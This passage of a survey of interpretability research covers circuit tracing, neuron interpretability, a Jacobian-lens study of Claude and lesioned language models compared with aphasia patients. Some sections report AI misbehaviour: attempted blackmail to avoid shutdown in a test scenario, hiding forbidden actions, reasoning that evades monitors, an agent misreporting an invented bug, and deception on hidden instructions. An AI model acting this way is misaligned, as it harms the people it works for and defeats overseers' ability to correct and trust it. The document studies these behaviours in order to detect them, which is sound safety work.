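| sum entering h2 | +6 | 0 | 0 | +3 |

The estimate for h1 is twice too large because it assumes that y keeps falling after h1 has reached zero. The estimate for h2 misses the effect because the ReLU is flat at −3. A small change to the sum does nothing there, and the gradient does not reflect that a large change would switch the unit on. A researcher who ranked parts by these estimates would discard h2.

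A common fix is to average the gradient over several points between the two runs. Here the gradient is 1 for half the way and 0 for the rest, so the average is 0.5 for both sums, and the estimates become −3 and +3, which are exact. Larger networks are nonlinear in more complicated ways, and the fix is less reliable there. EAP-IG, a widely used method, scores connections using such averages. *Certified Circuits* (2026) cites evidence that the circuits EAP-IG finds change markedly when researchers paraphrase the prompts that define the behaviour.

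Better estimates of single effects also don't solve the problem of combinations. When two parts are redundant, removing either one alone changes nothing, so even a perfect estimate would be zero for both. Researchers still rely heavily on gradients because every other method takes too much computation to cover a whole model. They use gradients, for example, to build attribution graphs, which map how parts influence one another on a single prompt.

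### Networks trained to have few connections

Researchers can also train a network with fewer connections to search. In *Weight-Sparse Transformers Have Interpretable Circuits* (2025), Gao and colleagues at OpenAI forced most of a transformer's weights to be zero throughout training, so each unit had only a few connections. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in a thousand was nonzero. They then chose simple tasks, such as closing a string in Python code with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it, and pruned each model to the parts needed for the task.

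The circuit for quotation marks is small enough to describe in full. One unit detects a quotation mark, another registers whether it is single or double, and an attention head near the end finds the opening mark and copies its type to where the string should close. On average, the circuits were about 16 times smaller than those from ordinary models that predicted text equally well. Their smaller size makes exhaustive testing far more feasible, because a circuit with ten connections has 1,024 subsets, whereas one with 160 has about 10⁴⁸.

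Gao and colleagues estimate that training and running sparse models takes 100 to 1,000 times as much compute as ordinary models with the same ability. For a model of a given size, setting more weights to zero made the circuits smaller but the predictions worse. Larger models improved this trade-off, but the researchers had trouble keeping the circuits readable beyond some tens of millions of nonzero weights. The method is therefore impractical for building a leading chatbot at present. It is most likely to be used to produce clean examples or to build a sparse stand-in for part of an ordinary model, though Gao and colleagues had made only preliminary attempts at such a stand-in.

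### Are ordinary units already readable?

In October 2026, Nick Cammarata of Goodfire argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that ordinary networks need no such treatment. Cammarata had helped establish the opposite view, that networks pack unrelated concepts into the same units and that researchers must untangle them before they can study anything. The best-known example was a unit in the image classifier InceptionV1 that responded to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars. Cammarata now thinks the unit detects a V shape. It also responds to foxes' faces and V-shaped flames, and rounded shapes suppress it.

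On this account, a unit that seems to do several things usually started with one function and gained the others step by step. Cammarata describes a unit in a language model that first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and eventually responded to "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". In other cases, a unit only seems to do several things because the tools used to study it are poor. One unit that responds to text about the Titanic appeared to have unrelated functions as well, but often it was detecting that the next word would be "boat", which could not be discovered with a tool that analyzed only the preceding text.

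The main figures come from a preliminary audit of the language model Qwen3-32B. A unit in the model can take positive or negative values, and Cammarata counts these two "poles" separately. The audit checked whether each pole has a single job, judging by the contexts that activate it. About 90% of poles had one main job, often with small related offshoots, about 7% had two related jobs, and 2% to 4% remained unexplained. In an earlier project, which Cammarata started at OpenAI in 2023, only 1.7% of units were interpretable by the most generous measure.

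The jump from 1.7% to 90% is not a like-for-like comparison, as the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz stressed in a review of the debate. The 2023 project studied GPT-2 XL, an older and smaller model. According to Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*, Cammarata has since returned to that model with modern AI tools and estimates that about 70% of a random sample of 500 units have one main meaning. That figure is fairer to compare with the 1.7%, though the standard for "one meaning" has changed along with the tools. Cammarata treats the percentage as a rough indication and concedes that it depends on how many weak activations are included and what counts as a single thing.

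Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, objected to that standard. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'* reports that Nanda found the definition of a single meaning too loose, thought several of the examples still looked like mixtures, and did not think the work significantly changed the big picture. Nanda also objected that a correct description of each unit would not guarantee a complete picture, because a unit for pointed objects might be part of a plan to take over the world when it is active together with a unit for socks. GPT-2 XL has 307,200 units to describe, and they form 47 billion pairs.

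Cammarata's partial reply is that each explained unit limits what its neighbours can be doing, as filled-in words do in a crossword, so explaining the whole network might be easier than explaining one chosen part. That would be true if most combinations of units did what one would expect from their members. Cammarata offers it as a working hypothesis and calls the essay's boldest conclusion, that this might be most of what interpretability needs, highly speculative.

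### How many units act at once

The number of combinations that matter also depends on how many units are active at once. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, the technical companion to the essay, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) describe units as sparse, easy to summarize in a few words, and predictable. They tested sparsity by ablation in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a model that sends each token through a few selected blocks of units. In each layer, they kept the 320 most active of the 4,096 units in the selected blocks and set the rest to zero. The model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts text, rose by only 2.9%. Similarly, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that units describe a model's activity as sparsely as the learned features researchers had adopted to replace them.

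The companion paper's sparsity figures came from one model. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) applied the same 2.9% limit to 23 models with 270 million to 35 billion parameters. The share of units needed for each token fell with model size, from 37.9% to 21.5% in the Gemma 3 family. But the number of units rose, and the largest Gemma 3 model needed about twenty times as many per token as the smallest. That means about 400 times as many pairs of active units, so by this measure larger models are harder to explain in full.

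Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, examined both what activates units and what they contribute to the output, and checked their findings by switching units off. A unit contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. One unit in Llama-3.1-8B adds the word "John" both for the password-cracking program John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel. This unit would look like a mixture of concepts if it were described only by its inputs, even though its output is simple.

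However, they usually had to change many units before a model got a fact wrong. These units mostly stood for concepts related to the fact, so a person could interpret them one by one. This is good evidence for both Cammarata's view that units are meaningful and Nanda's view that descriptions of single units don't determine what will happen when several change together.

### Working without a complete explanation

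*Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023) defended the goal of completely reverse-engineering neural networks, and estimated that this would take about as much effort as explaining biological ones. Two of the largest research groups have since turned to more immediate goals. In December 2025, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, which Nanda co-wrote, announced that Google DeepMind's team had moved from ambitious reverse-engineering to solving particular safety problems and measuring its progress on them.

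Anthropic's team followed a year later. Jack Lindsey wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* (3 December 2026) that the team had long aimed to understand models fully by breaking them into interpretable components and describing how those interact. Over the past year, it had moved towards work likely to help with AI safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, and towards describing what models do at other levels of abstraction.

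Some of the reasons are practical. Anthropic's models and others have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators need to know what was happening inside the models at the time. Reading a model's written reasoning may also become less informative. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Lindsey concludes that the need for monitors that inspect activations directly has become more urgent.

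Lindsey also acknowledges that a complete account of a model's mechanisms has been hard to reach, while translating internal activity into ordinary text is going better. Anthropic already bases monitors for its deployed models on such translation tools, though the team doesn't consider them reliable enough to be the main safeguard. Such a monitor can be useful without anyone having tested even the pairs of units, as long as its warnings are right often enough.

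## What have interventions explained about large language models?

The circuit for Mary and John explains how a small model from 2019 handles one kind of sentence. In March 2025, Anthropic researchers published a method for tracing circuits in much larger models and applied it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, then the company's lightweight commercial model. They built a more readable substitute for part of the model, used it to form hypotheses, and tested them by intervening on the original model.

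### A readable stand-in

*Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) trains a second network, called a cross-layer transcoder, to imitate the outputs of the model's MLP layers using features in place of the model's own units. Each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can add to the MLP output at that layer and every later one. The transcoder is also trained to keep few features active at once. The version for Claude 3.5 Haiku has 30 million features.

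A replacement model uses the transcoder in place of the original model's MLP layers. For an 18-layer test model, the best replacement predicted the same next token as the original on 50% of prompts. This figure excludes prompts on which the original was wrong or more than 80% confident, so easy predictions do not inflate it.

A full replacement model that agrees with the original model only half the time is not enough for studying a single answer. Goodfire, which replicated the method on a simple mechanism, distinguishes it from a local replacement model, which is built for one prompt. In the local version, the researcher adds back whatever the transcoder got wrong at each layer and copies the attention patterns from the original run. These corrections make the output match exactly, so the match is not evidence that the two models reach the answer in the same way.

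The attribution graph shows how the features in the local model influence one another on that prompt. Each arrow has the value

activation of the sending feature × weight between the two features.

Suppose, with made-up numbers, that a "Texas" feature has an activation of 4 and connects to a "say Austin" feature with a weight of 0.5, while a "say a capital" feature has an activation of 3 and connects to it with a weight of 1. Each arrow's value is the activation times the weight, so the arrows have values of 2 and 3, and "say Austin" receives 5 in total. The graph for even a short prompt can have millions of arrows. Pruning typically removes nine tenths of the features and other nodes, and the graph loses about 20% of the behaviour it accounted for. The pruned graph can still have tens of thousands of arrows, so researchers group similar features by hand under labels such as "Texas".

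A graph can be wrong even if every output is right. Suppose one layer of the original model doubles a value A to get B, and the next layer doubles B to get C. Because a transcoder feature can write to several layers, a single feature could read A and supply both B (as 2A) and C (as 4A). The graph would then lack the arrow from B to C. Setting B to zero in the original model would also set C to zero, but according to the graph, C would not change.

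Only an intervention on the original model can reveal such an error, though not every intervention does. Ameisen and colleagues hold the other MLP outputs fixed within the range of layers where they change a feature, so some effects inside that range match the graph by construction. The companion paper, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* by Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), therefore treats changes in the model's final answer as the most important test.

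### From Dallas to Austin

Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", and it answered "Austin". The model might have used a memorised link between the two cities, or it might have derived "Texas" from "Dallas" and then retrieved the capital of Texas. The attribution graph contained both a direct route from "Dallas" to "Austin" and a route through "Texas" features. The researchers settled how to label and group the features before they intervened.

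| Intervention | Result |
|---|---|
| suppress "Dallas" | "Texas" weakens, "say a capital" hardly changes, and the model names other state capitals |
| suppress "capital" | "say a capital" weakens, and "Texas" hardly changes |
| suppress "say a capital" | the model completes the sentence with something other than a capital |
| replace "Texas" with "California" | the model answers "Sacramento" |

The California features came from the same prompt with Oakland in place of Dallas. The swap is better evidence than the suppressions because the hypothesis predicted a specific new answer. But "Sacramento" is also the answer to the Oakland prompt, so the swap would have had the same result if the California features already carried that answer. The separate effects of suppressing "Dallas" and "capital" count against this possibility, and a later study tested it directly.

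### A rhyme chosen in advance

Lindsey and colleagues also asked the model for a rhyming couplet beginning "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". The model continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the second line began. The researchers had expected the model to improvise and look for a rhyme only at the end of the second line, since it produces one token at a time.

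When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features at the line break, the model changed the middle of the line to lead up to "habit". They also injected features for "rabbit" or "green" in 25 randomly chosen poems, and the model ended the line with the injected word in 70% of cases. In the carrot couplet, suppressing the features for both planned words, "rabbit" and "habit", and adding those for "green" affected the last word only when the researchers did it at the line break. If the added features simply made "green" more likely, they should also have worked later in the line.

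The injected word could override the rhyme. After a first line ending in "light", the model wrote a second line ending in "green". So the features control how the line ends, but the experiment doesn't show how the model finds words that rhyme. The researchers found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. Either the model does not always plan, or the transcoder failed to capture the plan in the other half.

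### Thirty-six plus fifty-nine

The graph for 36 + 59 showed that the model computed the approximate size of the sum and its last digit along separate routes. One route led to features for "near 92". The other used a feature that works like an entry in an addition table, for a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9, and led to "ends in 5". Together they gave 95. When the model was asked how it got the answer, its output described adding the ones, carrying the 1 and adding the tens, but the graph showed no sign of this method.

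Suppressing the features for "ends in 6" changed the answer to 98, as if the model had added last digits of 9 and 9. Suppressing "ends in 9" should then have given 92, from 6 and 6, but the model answered 91. Ameisen and colleagues warn against reading too much into such numbers. The interventions support the claim that these features determine the last digit, but not a rule for what happens when one is missing.

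The researchers also tested the table-entry feature in a harder case, a list of academic references in which the model had to supply the year for volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The feature was active there. Counting from 1959, volume 36 falls in 1995, so the model needed a year ending in 5. When the researchers replaced the feature with the one for 9 plus 9, the predicted year changed to 1998. The text contained no explicit sum, so the description of the feature held in a setting quite different from the one that suggested it.

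### How often tracing gives an answer

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that attribution graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They say the cases they present are selected successes, and that even these capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms.

The method also takes the attention patterns as given, so a graph can show what information moved from one word to another, but not why the attention heads moved it. For example, when the model supplied the opposite of "small" in French, the "opposite" features had a crucial effect on the "large" features. They seemed to do this by changing where heads attend, so the graph could not show the effect.

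Some of the interventions were also far stronger than anything in an ordinary run. The researchers set the "synonym" features to six times their natural activation to make the model give a synonym instead of an opposite, and the answer changed only when the features reached about four times that natural level. This shows what the features can do, but at ordinary levels they may have a weaker or different effect.

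Other groups have since adopted the method. Neuronpedia, a website for exploring features, hosts replications and extensions by researchers from Anthropic, Decode, EleutherAI, Goodfire and Google DeepMind.

### Words a model is ready to say

A July 2026 study of Claude began with a theory about brains. Circuits in the brain adjust our posture without our noticing, but we can describe a plan to go shopping and reason about it (Anthropic, *A global workspace in language models*, 2026). Global workspace theory explains this difference by proposing that the brain has a shared space of limited capacity, whose contents are available to many brain processes at once. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues (2026) looked for something that plays a similar role in Claude.

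Their tool, the Jacobian lens, uses gradients. For each layer, they calculate how a small change in the residual stream would change the final stream at the same and later positions, and average the result over 1,000 prompts:

J = average of (change in the final stream ÷ change in the stream at this layer).

Combining J with the model's last step, which turns the stream into scores, gives one direction for each token in the vocabulary. Averaging over prompts keeps directions that generally make the model more likely to say a word and discards those that do so in one unusual context. A direction that raises the score for "spider" by 0.4 on every prompt averages 0.4, while one that raises it by 1 on only one prompt in 1,000 averages 0.001. Gurnee and colleagues use "J-space component" to mean the part of an activation made up of a few of these directions, usually no more than 25.

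To swap two words, researchers measure how much of each word's direction the activation contains and exchange the amounts. If the directions are at right angles and the amounts are 4 for "spider" and 1 for "ant", the swap makes them 1 and 4 and leaves the rest of the activation unchanged. Claude Sonnet 4.5 completes "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is" with 8. Swapping "spider" and "ant" in this way changes the completion to 6, although neither word appears in the prompt or the answer.

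On 50 questions with an unspoken middle step, swaps of this kind produced the predicted answer 54% of the time in Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% of the time in both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. Gurnee and colleagues also tested the concern raised by the Dallas example, that the middle step might already contain the answer. If swapping in "ant" worked only because "ant" included some "6", swapping the middle step and swapping the answer should take effect at the same depth. Swapping the middle step took effect earlier, by a median of about 17% of the model's depth.

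Another control compared the J-space component of each middle step's representation with the rest of that representation. The researchers built the representation without the lens, by averaging activations over prompts that imply the step. The J-space component made up only about 10% to 15% of its variance.

| Part swapped, on 90 questions | Predicted answer |
|---|---|
| the words' lens directions | 60% |
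| the J-space component | 61% |
| everything outside it | 28% |
| everything outside it, with J-space held at its ordinary values | 6% |

The last row suggests that most of the larger part's effect depends on later layers turning it back into J-space activity. These experiments also left less opportunity than distributed alignment search does to find a direction that merely fits the hypothesis, because the lens comes from general text and nobody trained its directions to produce the predicted answers.

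The swaps are unreliable, though. To test whether one direction can serve many purposes, the researchers made the same swap, such as France for China, in prompts about capitals, languages and continents. Across sixteen such uses of countries, months, animals and number words, 76 of 192 swaps gave the predicted answer, rising to 101 at double strength. Countries worked best and number words worst, either because the model handles small numbers outside this space or because the lens fails to find the directions the model uses for them.

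### What a swap leaves unchanged

Gurnee and colleagues then asked which tasks don't need this part of the activations. They gave Sonnet 4.5 a passage in Spanish and replaced "Spanish" with "French" in that part while the model read the question.

| Task | Answer after the swap |
|---|---|
| name the language | French |
| name a famous author who wrote in it | Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez |
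| continue the passage | still Spanish |
| say whether the passage changes language | still correct |

Results on eight passages followed the same pattern. The word "Spanish" appeared in the lens in all four tasks, so its presence alone did not show whether the model was using it. A neuroscientist might object that this is a single dissociation, and that naming an author may be more fragile than continuing a text. But fragility would explain a wrong or garbled answer, not why the model named Victor Hugo in particular.

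A second experiment used line width. Sonnet 4.5 can match the line width of a passage it continues, and it can also report that width in characters. When the researchers swapped numbers in the forties for numbers in the sixties, the reported width changed from 46 to 65, but the model still broke its lines in the same place. Evidently the model also has the line width in a form that the swap doesn't affect.

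Removing the ten strongest lens directions at each token had a similarly selective effect. The researchers kept the directions for words the model was about to say, to avoid simply deleting the answer. When they removed directions across the widest range of layers, accuracy on two-step questions fell almost to zero, but the model remained nearly as good at judging whether a text was positive or negative and at answering multiple-choice questions. Its performance on mathematical problems fell much less when it wrote out its working, presumably because the text then contained the intermediate results.

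The parallel with the brain is limited. Gurnee and colleagues found no clearly separate input processors, and the model shares information in one pass through its layers, whereas in the brain theory, sharing depends on signals that travel in loops. They take no position on whether the model has experiences. The neuroscientists Dehaene and Naccache wrote a commentary, *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026), after several rounds of exchange with Jack Lindsey, and Anthropic's researchers added some findings partly in response to the neuroscientists' questions.

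The tool is also incomplete. It has a direction only for concepts that a single token can name. It lists concepts without showing how they relate, so "spider", "legs" and "eight" may all appear without any sign of which belongs to which. The researchers can't make sense of some lists. They also can't predict which tasks will depend on the J-space, so "flexible reasoning uses it and automatic processing doesn't" remains a rough summary of the tasks they tried.

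### Removing the idea of a test

The lens is also useful in safety testing. A model that recognises a test may behave well because it is being tested, in which case its good behaviour is weak evidence of how it would behave elsewhere. Gurnee and colleagues examined this in a scenario where Sonnet 4.5, acting as an assistant with access to a company's email, learns that an executive is having an affair and plans to shut the assistant down that day. As the model read the emails, the lens showed words such as "leverage" and "threat", but also "fake" and "fictional".

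The researchers removed the directions for 28 tokens related to artificial situations, including "fictional", "simulation" and "benchmark", and ran six prompts 30 times each with and without the removal.

| | Ordinary runs | Directions removed |
|---|---|---|
| model states that the situation is a test | 71% | 3% |
| model attempts blackmail | 0 of 180 | 13 of 180 (7%) |

The intervention therefore brought out a tendency that had not appeared in the ordinary test. The model still refused in most of the altered runs, often because it judged blackmail to be wrong whatever its situation. Recognising the test was therefore only one reason for its good behaviour.

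The 7% does not estimate how often the model would attempt blackmail outside a test, because all six prompts concern the same kind of scenario and removing the directions may put the model in states that it would not reach on its own. The list also includes "fake", "sham" and the word fragment "fals", which concern falsehood in general, so removing them could affect the model's judgement of deceit as well as its recognition of tests. An evaluator can still act on the result as a warning, but showing that test recognition alone suppressed the blackmail would require separating those effects.

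### Steering without an explanation

An intervention can reliably change a model's behaviour even if nobody knows how it works. Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026) announced Sofroniew and colleagues' study of how Claude Sonnet 4.5 represents emotions such as desperation. As Gurnee and colleagues summarise it, the same internal directions represent an emotion whether it belongs to the user, a character in a story or the assistant. This makes the directions hard to interpret from their activity alone. If the direction for desperation is active while the model answers a distressed user, it may only represent the user's state. If adding the direction changes the model's behaviour, that shows it has an influence, but not whose desperation it represents.

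The Luo Lab, a neuroscience laboratory at Stanford, sees the study as a kind of psychiatric monitoring and intervention for language models. The lab considers it debatable whether we can learn anything about the emotional computations of brains from those of a model. It thinks neuroscientists can learn from the attempt to analyse a system when every part can be inspected but it is unclear how the parts work together.

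When the aim is only to change a model's behaviour, the obvious alternative to an internal intervention is a written instruction. Zhengxuan Wu, Aryaman Arora and colleagues compared the two in *AxBench* (2025), using Gemma models with 2 and 9 billion parameters. Each answer had to include a given concept, follow the user's request and read fluently. Another language model scored each of these from 0 to 2, and a zero on any of them made the total zero, which penalised steering so strong that it ruined the text. Asking for the concept in the prompt worked better than every method of steering the activations, and features from sparse autoencoders did poorly.

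Arad, Mueller and Belinkov disputed the verdict on sparse autoencoders later that year in *SAEs Are Good for Steering – If You Select the Right Features*. People usually label a feature by the text that activates it, but a feature that detects a concept need not make the model write about it, and they found that few features did both. When they discarded features with little effect on the output, steering worked two to three times as well, about as well as methods trained on labelled examples. So *AxBench* had partly measured how researchers choose features. Its result about prompting stands, but a method can steer a model without explaining much about it. For example, writing "mention the Golden Gate Bridge" in a prompt doesn't explain how a model represents the bridge.

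### Useful results or full explanations

In December 2025, Google DeepMind's team announced a "pragmatic" approach, in which researchers begin with a problem that matters for safety, choose a measurable task that stands in for it, and try the simplest methods first. They judge a method by whether it does better on that task than the alternatives, including prompting. One of the team's main examples was earlier work at Anthropic on steering Sonnet 4.5 away from recognising tests, which did not require an explanation of how the model distinguishes a test from a real situation.

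This standard protects researchers from explanations that are satisfying but wrong, which is important because, as the earlier examples show, circuits and alignments can pass their tests for bad reasons. But a task can measure only what its designers thought to include. An intervention that works through an unnatural route may score well on the task and then fail in a new situation, and an explanation of the route would help researchers anticipate that failure.

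Leo Gao of OpenAI, who worked on the sparse transformers, replied the same month in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* that it was far too early to give up on full explanations. He argued that researchers had been finding simpler and more faithful circuits and that many promising approaches remained untried. The change of direction at Google DeepMind and Anthropic shows where two large groups expect results soon, but not whether the longer project would have failed.

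One experiment in the workspace study suggests that even a partial explanation can lead to a useful method. If a model's silent reasoning uses directions for words it could say, training it to say certain things when interrupted should change how it reasons without interruption. To test this, Gurnee and colleagues interrupted unfinished tasks with a question asking Haiku 4.5 to reflect, and trained it only on written reflections about honesty and other principles. They then tested it without asking it to reflect.

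In one test, the model had to summarise the progress of an agent that had failed to find a software bug and had invented one. Summaries were scored from 0 (admitting the invention) to 1 (presenting the bug as real), and the training lowered the average score from 0.25 to 0.07. Removing 176 lens directions for words related to ethics and reflection raised the trained model's average to 0.22, but left the untrained model's at 0.25. Most of the improvement therefore depended on those directions.

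The second test, of whether the model would follow hidden instructions to deceive a user, gave a less clear result. Training reduced the deception score from 0.38 to 0.05, and removing 63 directions raised it to 0.23. But removing them also raised the untrained model's score by 0.10, so part of the 0.18 rise in the trained model may be unrelated to the training.

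## Do damaged networks fail as damaged brains do?

The experiments on Claude checked explanations of the model against the model itself. *Stroke Lesions as a Rosetta Stone for Language Model Interpretability* (Fridriksson, Newman-Norlund and colleagues, 2026) proposes an outside standard based on people whose language was impaired by a stroke. Neurologists have spent more than a century working out which kinds of brain damage cause which language errors. If damage to one part of a language model causes the same errors as damage to one region of the brain, the two parts may do related work, and the two systems may share some of their organisation.

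A match could also arise in other ways. "Goat" is close in meaning to "sheep" in any system that has learned English, so a slightly damaged system may confuse them however it is organised. The test can also produce a match because it allows few kinds of failure. Someone who fails to name a picture can only say nothing, a wrong word or a non-word, and two systems with nothing else in common might do each of these at similar rates. If researchers try thousands of kinds of damage, some will probably produce errors like any given patient's by chance.

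### From symptoms to a map of the brain

Aphasia is a language disorder that results from brain damage, most often a stroke. Clinicians sort it into types by whether a person speaks fluently, understands others and can repeat what they hear. People with Broca's aphasia speak in short, effortful phrases and drop small words and word endings, but understand others fairly well. People with Wernicke's aphasia speak fluently but convey little meaning, and they understand others poorly.

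To make a lesion-symptom map, a neurologist outlines the damaged tissue on each patient's brain scan. Software fits the scans to a standard brain, divides it into regions and calculates how much of each region the patient has lost. Researchers then look for regions where patients with more damage make more errors of a certain kind. They shuffle the patients' scores many times to see how often a link as strong arises by chance. Strokes often destroy neighbouring regions together, so a map can link errors to one region when damage to another caused them.

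Fridriksson and colleagues ran this analysis in reverse, using the picture-naming errors of 214 patients and the sentence-completion errors of 184 to predict brain damage. In patients left out of the fitting, naming errors explained at most 26% of the variation in damage to any one region.

### Comparing a damaged model with patients

They then damaged LLaVA-1.6, a model with 13 billion parameters that answers questions about pictures. In one layer at a time, they changed some of the weights by the rule

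new weight = old weight × (1 + random noise).

The researchers gave each damaged version the same tests as the patients and used the equations from the patients to predict a brain lesion from its errors. They compared this predicted lesion with the average lesion of the five patients whose errors were most similar. The match was closer than with five random patients for 67% of the 1,987 damaged versions tested on naming and 68% of the 2,228 tested on sentence completion. The average gain in correlation was small, at 0.013 for naming and 0.071 for sentence completion.

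This result is weak evidence about the language model, because the model contributes only a list of error rates. An invented list, such as 50% correct answers, 30% related words and 20% silence, could also pass the test. The researchers had fitted their equations to all the patients, so the equations would predict the typical lesion of patients with such errors, and the five most similar patients would tend to have that lesion. The comparison with random patients therefore mainly tests whether errors predict lesions in people, and a comparison with invented lists would have been a better control.

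Fridriksson and colleagues raise a similar doubt about a second finding, that the model's errors of meaning and errors of sound pointed to different pathways in the brain. That separation may come from the patients' data. Errors of sound were also much rarer in the model, probably because it works with tokens and has no stage for assembling sounds. Two of the researchers have stakes in companies that hold patents on the method.

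In a follow-up, *Lesioned Multimodal Language Models Reproduce Aphasic Picture-Naming Patterns*, Yang, Guan and colleagues (2026) tried to match damaged models to 278 individual patients. They tested 4,000 combinations of layer, amount of damage and noise, each with 50 random draws, and kept the best match for each patient. For 97.8% of patients, some damaged version came close enough in at least six of seven response categories.

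Much of that success comes from the number of settings searched. With only five random settings, the share of patients matched fell to 34.9%. Artificial profiles, in which the researchers drew the rate for each category independently, matched 25.8% of patients. So the model reproduces some of the ways errors occur together in patients, but its advantage over the artificial profiles is modest, and it disappears if a match requires agreement on only five categories. Restricting the damage to the units most involved in naming changed the result by about one percentage point.

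The two studies also produced different results for the same model. Fridriksson and colleagues found the earliest layers relatively robust, whereas Yang and colleagues found that damage there did the most harm. The model named 20% of pictures correctly on average after damage to the first layer and 72% after damage to the last. The earlier study used weaker noise, which may explain part of the difference.

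### Similar categories, different symptoms

Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) made the stronger claim, in *Component-Level Lesioning of Language Models Reveals Clinically Aligned Aphasia Phenotypes*, that damaging chosen parts of a model reproduces particular types of aphasia. They trained copies of two models on transcripts of patients with Broca's or Wernicke's aphasia, and noted which parts contributed most to the training. Destroying up to 2% of those parts in the original models lowered a clinical language score more than destroying the same number of random parts. But the score is a single measure of severity, so it can't distinguish types of aphasia. The evidence for types came largely from examples, such as a model that answered "How are you today?" with only "Yes". In one of the two models, as the damage increased, the scores after "Broca" and "Wernicke" damage became nearly equal.

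Resemblance to a type can hide large differences. Suppose patients show three symptoms in 40%, 20% and 10% of their texts, and a damaged model shows them in 4%, 2% and 1%. The symptoms occur in the same proportions, so the model matches this type perfectly, although it shows each symptom only a tenth as often. Even if the rates were equal, the symptoms might occur together in patients' texts but separately in the model's.

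Roll, Kries and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models*, looked for such differences. In five models with about a billion parameters each, they set to zero between 25% and 100% of the weights in one part of one layer. Another language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, checked the outputs for individual symptoms, as well as 5,000 texts from people with aphasia and 1,000 from people without it. The table gives the average rate of a symptom in each group.

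| Symptoms | People | Damaged models |
|---|---|---|
| meaning | 17.6% | 4.4% |
| grammar | 18.5% | 1.1% |
| fluency | 13.9% | 1.4% |
| speech sounds | 4.4% | 0.2% |
| repetition, stock phrases, going off topic | 15.1% | 32.3% |

Trouble finding words appeared in 22.2% of the human texts but only 0.3% of the models' outputs. The models' rates were lower partly because many of the lesions were mild or in late layers, where they had almost no effect, while most of the human texts came from people with a diagnosis. The mix of symptoms is better evidence than these rates. Among outputs with at least one symptom, the symptom in the last row of the table still dominated in the models. Even that excess is uncertain, because it varied a good deal from model to model and because the models always chose the most likely next token, which encourages repetition.

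Symptoms also combined differently in models than in people. In a smaller set of texts that speech-language pathologists had labelled, 33 pairs of symptoms tended to occur together in people, but only three did in models. Fifty of the 306 human texts fitted a classical type of aphasia, and none of the 255 model texts did. Roll and colleagues conclude that the patterns of human aphasia depend on how the brain is organised, and are not inevitable when language is disrupted. The evidence supports this for small models, but in a model with 7 billion parameters, removing parts of a single layer caused no detectable symptoms.

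### Broca's aphasia for one answer

In October, *Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* (2026) reported that damage could produce a chosen type of aphasia after all, if researchers searched for the right attention heads to switch off. The researchers asked 11 models to tell the story of Cinderella or explain how to make a sandwich. A classifier trained on patients' transcripts judged whether each answer resembled Broca's aphasia, Wernicke's aphasia, other aphasia, ordinary speech or a "model scramble", a failure no patient would produce. They switched off the most promising heads until the classifier gave the chosen type a probability above 0.5, then restored any that were not needed.

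The search reached its target in 54 of 66 cases. For example, after losing 101 heads, Llama-2-13B-chat could no longer tell the story of Cinderella in coherent sentences, though it still answered that it knew the story. But on other prompts, models with Broca-like or Wernicke-like damage showed the intended type in only 1 of 184 answers. The damage harmed language in general, and the intended type appeared almost only in the answer that had guided the search. A patient's type of aphasia does not normally depend on which story they are telling.

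Steering worked better on new prompts. The researchers steered undamaged models with vectors computed from patients' and ordinary speakers' transcripts, and the classifier found the intended type in 67 of 153 answers. This shows that the models can imitate the style of the transcripts, as one would expect of systems that learn from text, but not that they are organised like the speakers' brains.

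| | February | May | October |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models | one, 13 billion parameters | five, about 1 billion each | 11, up to 13 billion |
| Damage | noise in one layer | weights in one part of a layer set to zero | selected attention heads switched off |
| Measure | response types in two clinical tests | individual symptoms, rated by a language model | classifier, checked by experts |
| Main comparison | random patients | human texts | other search methods and new prompts |
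| Result | predicted lesions match similar patients in 67–68% of cases | different rates and mixtures of symptoms | intended type in 54 of 66 searches, but 1 of 184 new answers |

Much of the disagreement comes from how researchers choose the damage. In the October search and the follow-up with 278 patients, researchers looked for damage that made a network resemble a patient, while Roll and colleagues measured what damage usually does. A large set of lesions can include a match for almost any patient, even if most of the lesions match no patient.

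The comparison also depends on the error categories used. Yang and colleagues had no category for machine failures, so when a damaged model called a tractor "sassd", the answer counted as a neologism, the clinical term for an invented word. The October classifier could have labelled such an answer a scramble.

### Predicting an intervention on a real brain

A stricter test is whether a model predicts the effects of intervening on a particular brain. The fly simulation did this for feeding. In *Biologically informed cortical models predict optogenetic perturbations*, Sourmpis, Petersen and colleagues (2026) tried it with networks trained to reproduce recordings from mouse cortex.

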